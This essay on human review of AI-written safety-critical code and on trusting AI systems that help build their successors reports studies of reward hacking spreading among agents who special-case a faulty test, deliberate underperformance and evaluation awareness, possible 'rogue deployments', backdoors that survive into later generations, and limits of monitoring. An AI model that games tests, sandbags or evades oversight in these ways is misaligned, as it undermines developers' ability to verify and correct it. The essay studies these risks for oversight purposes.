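*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) offers a theory of what happens when safety engineers start from an AI's work. The paper is about hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could cause harm, rather than code review. But it criticises having people check an AI's draft, which is also what they do when they review an agent's code.

The "shadow" is whatever the AI's draft stops people from considering. Siddique proposes four causes and gives each a number, the fraction of an engineer's ability that remains:

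- **Framing (0.8):** engineers look mainly for the kinds of hazard already in the draft.
- **Attention (0.3):** they spend about 70% of their effort checking the draft, leaving 30% to search for what it missed.
- **Confidence (0.7):** they discard some of their own findings because the AI didn't list them.
- **Time (0.6):** managers see how quickly the AI finished and cut the schedule by 40%.

Multiplying these factors leaves the engineer with about 10% of their normal ability to find hazards that the AI missed. Siddique assumes that an engineer alone finds 85% of hazards and the AI finds 65%. An engineer reviewing the AI's draft would then find 85% × about 10%, or 8.6%, of the 35% that the AI missed. Together they would find 68% of hazards, well below the 85% that the engineer would find alone.

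| Arrangement | Hazards found, in Siddique's examples |
|---|---|
| One engineer without AI | 85% |
| AI drafts, an engineer reviews | 68% |
| AI only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine results | 88% |
| An engineer works first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

These percentages are all illustrative. Siddique chose plausible values, drawing on research into automation bias, and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The ranking also depends on assumptions that differ between the arrangements. The third arrangement with AI uses three engineers, and with only one the same formula gives 84%. The examples apply the time cut when the AI drafts first but not when the engineer goes first, although Siddique says that time pressure affects both. With the same 40% cut, the engineer-first figure falls from 90% to about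 67%, no better than reviewing an AI draft.

Siddique also makes an arithmetical error, saying that an engineer reviewing an AI draft does as well as an unaided one once the AI finds 74% of hazards. The paper's formula gives about 84%. Under the paper's assumptions, the AI would have to be almost as good as the engineer for the arrangement to do no harm.

Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives a rough check of the idea on code. Their AI reviews identified 42% of the faults, and unaided developers found 50%. If developers given the AI reviews had searched the rest of the code as well as unaided developers did, and if the faults that the AI missed were no harder for people, the combined total would have been about 71%. The actual total was 50%, which implies that developers kept a little over a quarter of their normal ability to find what the AI had missed. The prediction from Siddique's numbers,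 without the time cut, is about a sixth. The faults that the AI missed were probably harder than average for people too, so anchoring may explain only part of the shortfall. The comparison also mixes averages with medians. It supports the direction of Siddique's theory, but not the particular numbers.

Siddique concludes that projects should qualify the whole workflow, including how people use the AI, and not only the tool. Two hazard analyses can look identical even if an engineer thought one through and merely approved the other, so assessors would need to ask how the team produced each one. The same question applies to a signed code review.

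### Where AI help improves review

AI assistance doesn't always make people worse reviewers. Skitka's aided group did better overall. In a third condition of Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers received a supposedly AI-written review that correctly identified every planted fault. They usually kept all of its findings, so reviewers do act on good advice. The large gain described earlier came from combining Claude Opus 5's findings with a separate set from human reviewers. That gain is less certain to carry over, because an engineer who reads the AI's comments first may miss some of what the human reviewers found.

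*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish company that makes software for connected cars. Developers generally preferred an AI tool that offered its review upfront to one that waited for questions, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The experiment measured preferences, so it doesn't show that the tool helped anyone find more defects.

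### Remedies for weak review

Tufano and colleagues suggest withholding the AI's review until the engineer has submitted their own. This takes little effort and keeps the engineer's search separate from the AI's. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* recommends "cognitive forcing functions", which make developers evaluate and justify a decision before they accept an AI suggestion. It cites evidence that these reduce overreliance in AI-assisted decisions, though not specifically in safety-critical code review. If a project uses two human reviewers, they should also work separately, because a second crew member helped little in the flight experiments.

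**Specification-first review.** A reviewer can work out what AI-written code should do before reading it. For the rate limiter, the engineer would read the requirement, choose extreme values and write down the expected result, −29,900, before opening the code. Some of Khojah and colleagues' participants did something similar by repeatedly comparing the code with the prompt on its label. A safety project should use the approved requirement instead, because the prompt may contain the same mistake as the code.

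*The Specification as Quality Gate* gives some indirect support, since it tested AI reviewers rather than people. Claude found all five textbook boundary errors. When finding the bugs required knowledge of the application and the reviewers had no specification, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. Each experiment used only five functions, so the percentages mean little, but any reviewer, human or AI, will struggle to find a violation of a rule it hasn't seen.

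**Seeded defects.** A project can plant known faults in a copy of the code and count how many its reviewers find. Suppose they find 45 of 50 planted faults and 18 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, they have found about 90% of the real faults, and about two remain. This estimate is imprecise, because 45 out of 50 is consistent with a true detection rate from about 78% to 97%. The planted faults also have to resemble the agent's own mistakes, and the project has to keep them out of the product. Seeding also exposes reviewers to faults more often, which may keep them alert.

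In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) tried planting bugs to train 917 students in an introductory C course. When an AI assistant wrote a correct program, the platform usually replaced it with a version containing a small fault. Students were more likely to edit the code directly, and to succeed on their next attempt, after a planted bug than after a failure caused by their own prompts. But their teachers had warned them about mistakes, and failing tests showed that a fault existed. The study supports planted bugs as practice in repairing code, but doesn't measure whether students would have noticed the faults unaided.

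**Limits on change size.** Khojah and colleagues recommend that company policies restrict the size of AI-written changes and discourage whole-file generation. A 200-line limit makes each review manageable, but splitting 20,000 lines into 100 changes leaves just as much to read. The project also needs to stop the AI agent from submitting code faster than people can review it.

**Reviewing evidence instead of code.** If a sound analyser shows that none of the 20,000 lines can cause an overflow, reviewers can stop looking for overflows and concentrate on whether the code does the right thing. A full proof can save more reading, unless the specification is as long as the code. Reviewers can also accept a list of passed checks as uncritically as they accept code, which is risky because agents sometimes weaken their own proofs.

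### Can human review justify a high error-detection rating?

With a TD1 rating under ISO 26262, the project would not have to qualify its coding agent. TD1 requires "high" confidence in error detection, but the standard doesn't define "high" as a percentage. Because qualifying the agent may not be possible, the team has a strong incentive to assume that its reviews work.

Human review alone is a weak basis for TD1. In the best available experiment, which used code written by people, reviewers missed half the planted faults, although those faults were common and the programs were short. Car makers have long relied on reviews of human-written code, but they combined review with analysis and testing, and their reviewers had far less to read than reviewers of AI-written code do.

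The case for a TD1 rating is much stronger when several measures cover each kind of error. For overflow in the rate limiter, a project could rely on range analysis and tests at the extremes, even if the reviewer missed the problem. For a misread requirement, one engineer could write the expected results before seeing the code, and another could review the code separately. The project could then support the rating with its detection rates on planted faults and its records of review speed. An assessor might reasonably accept TD1 on that evidence, but not on a signed record that somebody had read the code.

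## The comparison with trusting AI systems that build AI

AI developers now also have a tool qualification problem. They use their current models to write training code, run experiments and evaluate new models, so an unqualified tool helps produce and check the next one. An error in the code that trains a coding agent's successor could affect every project that later relies on the successor, whereas an error that the agent puts into the rate limiter affects only the aircraft that carry it.

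Few authors make this comparison directly. *When AI Builds AI*, a Georgetown University workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, comes close. It describes some observers who fear that automated AI research will weaken people's ability to understand and control AI, and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing software. If the second group is right, an agent in an AI laboratory is another development tool, and the four positions on qualification should apply to it too. No laboratory is known to have applied them to its own work, so the implications of each position have to be inferred.

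### How much of the work AI now does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. In October, Infobae reported, citing the company's securities filing, that the share for September was over 90%.

Research is less automated than coding. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story on KSL from September 2026, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August and collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of it fully autonomously. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. The share Claude led had been under 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

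Google DeepMind's figures suggest a slower change. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI had automated some components, but people remained involved. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's account of the findings. A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are about different things, and an interview is weaker evidence than a report.

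METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's view that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

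### What each position would mean for a training run

A training run depends on code that selects the data and updates the model's parameters, and often on a reward function that scores the model's answers. Evaluations then help the developer decide whether to release the model. An agent that writes the training code resembles a development tool, because its errors can enter the new model, while one that runs the evaluations resembles a verification tool.

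| Position | Applied to a training run | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Verify everything the AI writes | Engineers review all the code and test the trained model | Nobody can review the model's parameters |
| Qualify only the checker | Sound checkers accept or reject code that has an exact requirement | Good behaviour has no exact requirement |
| Qualify a fixed model | One tested model prepares new runs without review | The research tasks and the models keep changing |
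| Give AI evaluators credit | Models judge the successor and sort the records of what agents did | The evaluator may share the successor's faults |

**Full verification.** People already struggle to read everything. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human code review has become a bottleneck. The company's monitoring has a similar limit. IT之家 reports that each week software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work for further checks and sends the 50 with the highest priority, or one in 2,000, to people. As with the triage tools described earlier, what matters is how many serious cases are among the other 99,950, and nobody can work that out from the number of transcripts flagged.

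Reading all the training code would not verify the model it produces. Suppose engineers ask an AI agent for a reward function that gives a coding model one point for each test it passes. The agent writes exactly that, and every reviewer approves it. The model may learn to pass tests by cheating, even though the code contains no mistake.

Some parts of a training run have exact requirements. For example, a data filter must remove every document on an exclusion list, and a trusted prover could check that it does, whether a person or an AI wrote the filter.

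In a test close to this arrangement, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the code run faster while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. If the checks are good enough, the developer can use the faster code without trusting Claude. But faster code often adds numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and a check that allows for these differences will also accept a real error of the same size.

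A developer could freeze one model, test it on past training runs and then let it prepare new runs without review. The published success rates are far too low for that. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The tests would also have to resemble research that nobody has done yet. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of public models, reports that measurement is becoming more difficult.

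In an outside review in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticized the survey's sample size and the wording of its questions, and noted that it is hard to get accurate answers to such surveys. An aviation assessor might send back a weak qualification argument for similar reasons.

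Laboratories already rely on AI evaluators, even for some of the figures above. To produce the 26% figure, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 development tasks from its internal records. Claude analysed how staff and AI carried out each task, and a separate Claude grader rated how automated the task was. A Claude judge also selected which coding sessions counted towards the 76% figure.

Claude also reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. All of those bugs had got past the checks in use at the time, so this figure is a better measure of what the review adds than an overall detection rate would be. It supports using the review only in addition to existing checks, since about two thirds of the bugs would still have got through.

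The correlated errors between models described earlier are a problem when an AI model evaluates its successor. If developers also use the evaluator's verdicts as the training reward, training will favour whatever the evaluator wrongly approves.

Researchers still don't know whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and Anthropic set Claude agents to work on the problem. It measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability the supervision recovered. Two researchers recovered about 23% in a week, while the agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

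### When agents see each other's cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on what happens when agents can read each other's work. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade special-casing the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

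When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Without seeing any teammate's work, 30 of 68 agents also cheated after being told in a single sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Many development systems use that rule, which would probably be apparent to a coding agent on a safety project.

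The most important result for AI evaluators is that showing rejected cheats to other agents led some of them to cheat too. An AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all marked "rejected", and 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record cheated. A project that measured only the reviewer's miss rate would not have found this effect.

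The timing of acceptance also mattered. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed the cheat without a label, but 82% did if the cheat was already marked "accepted". Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

These results may not generalise far, because most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most of them. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

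The experiments also don't show cheating passing from one model to its successor, because the models' parameters stayed fixed. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% for agents that started with an empty record). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. Vaid says it is an open problem whether an accepted cheat would have a lasting effect if it entered a training set.

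### Where the comparison breaks down

The rate limiter's contract allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and engineers will still agree next year on whether −30,100 is wrong. There is no such contract for the claim that the successor is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what its developers intend. Developers can test for particular faults, such as cheating or deception, but they can't list every form that misalignment might take. A more capable model may also fail in ways its predecessors couldn't. DO-178C sets its levels by the worst effect of a failure, which is hard to determine for a general-purpose successor.

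Tool qualification also assumes that a tool's errors are accidents. A compiler bug appears on the same inputs whether or not anyone is testing the compiler. A trained model may recognise a test and behave better during it, in which case the 3/*n* rule can't be used to predict how the model behaves at work. Google's safety report includes a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

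There is some evidence for this concern. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Even this cautious conclusion would not apply to a static analyser, which has no motives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If a model does worse at the research meant to check models like itself, its developer has to find out whether it lacks skill or is holding back, and a low score alone can't show which.

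Errors can also pass from one generation to the next. Compilers had this problem first, because developers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the old one. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler altered to insert a back door into the login program and to copy the alteration into each new version of the compiler. He could then remove the alteration from the source code, and every later version would still contain it.

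David Wheeler later worked out a defence. Engineers compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the same source again, and compare the output bit by bit with the suspect compiler's executable. Any difference needs an explanation. This works because the source code determines what the compiled program should be. Training has no equivalent check, because two runs on different data or hardware give different parameters, and engineers can't tell from the parameters whether a difference is harmful.

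Experiments provide evidence that models can pass on traits through data that looks harmless. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues asked a model with a preference for owls to write lists of numbers. When they trained another copy of the same original model on those lists, it picked up the preference. The effect generally disappeared when the second model came from a different original model. A laboratory that trains each model on its predecessor's output may be closer to the case where both models share an origin.

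An example with invented numbers shows why the evaluator's independence matters here. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of acquiring a serious fault that its evaluators miss. If every later model inherits the fault and its evaluators can't see it either, the tenth generation has a 40% chance of having one. If later evaluators instead find and remove 90% of inherited faults, the chance never rises much above 5.5%. Anthropic also warns, without giving numbers, that today's rare misalignment could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent but less understood.

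The last difference is that an aviation authority can refuse to accept a tool, while METR had no power to stop a training run. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's data, but Anthropic could redact what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

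AI developers set their own thresholds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. In aviation, the applicant wouldn't make the final decision on such a question. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, a step towards outside checking.

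### Proposals for a checker of AI behaviour

Some researchers want to carry the checker argument over to AI systems themselves. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose combining three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
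- **Verifier:** a program that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

For an AI system that commands the actuator on an aircraft's control surface, the world model would describe how the surface and the aircraft respond. The specification might limit the load on the wing, and the verifier would have to show that no permitted command pushes the load past that limit. The guarantee can also be a bound on the probability of harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme led by Dalrymple, to develop this approach.

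Critics see the greatest difficulty in the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody has rules or measurements accurate enough to prove strong claims about complicated physical systems. Engineers can model an actuator well, but a proof about a general-purpose assistant would need a model of how people respond to it.

Supporters reply that a world model can be conservative without being complete. It can include a range of possible outcomes, and a monitor can switch to a simpler backup system when events depart from the predictions. As with proof-carrying code, the AI can also submit a proof with each plan or small controller it proposes, so nobody has to prove anything about the AI itself.

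Later results give each side some support. The programme assumed that AI would eventually write most of the proofs, and the 180 million lines Claude wrote about open-source libraries suggest that this was reasonable. But AI-written specifications for ordinary programs have often been too weak or have repeated the code's own mistakes, and specifying acceptable effects on the world is much harder.

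The supporters' reply is most convincing for narrow systems with well-understood physics. It is weaker for a new general-purpose model, which is neither narrow nor well understood. A developer could demand proofs that an agent's training code never reads the hidden evaluation questions, or never changes its own access rights. But the developer would still have to rely on tests, and on the people or AI systems that judge them, to determine whether the resulting model is honest.
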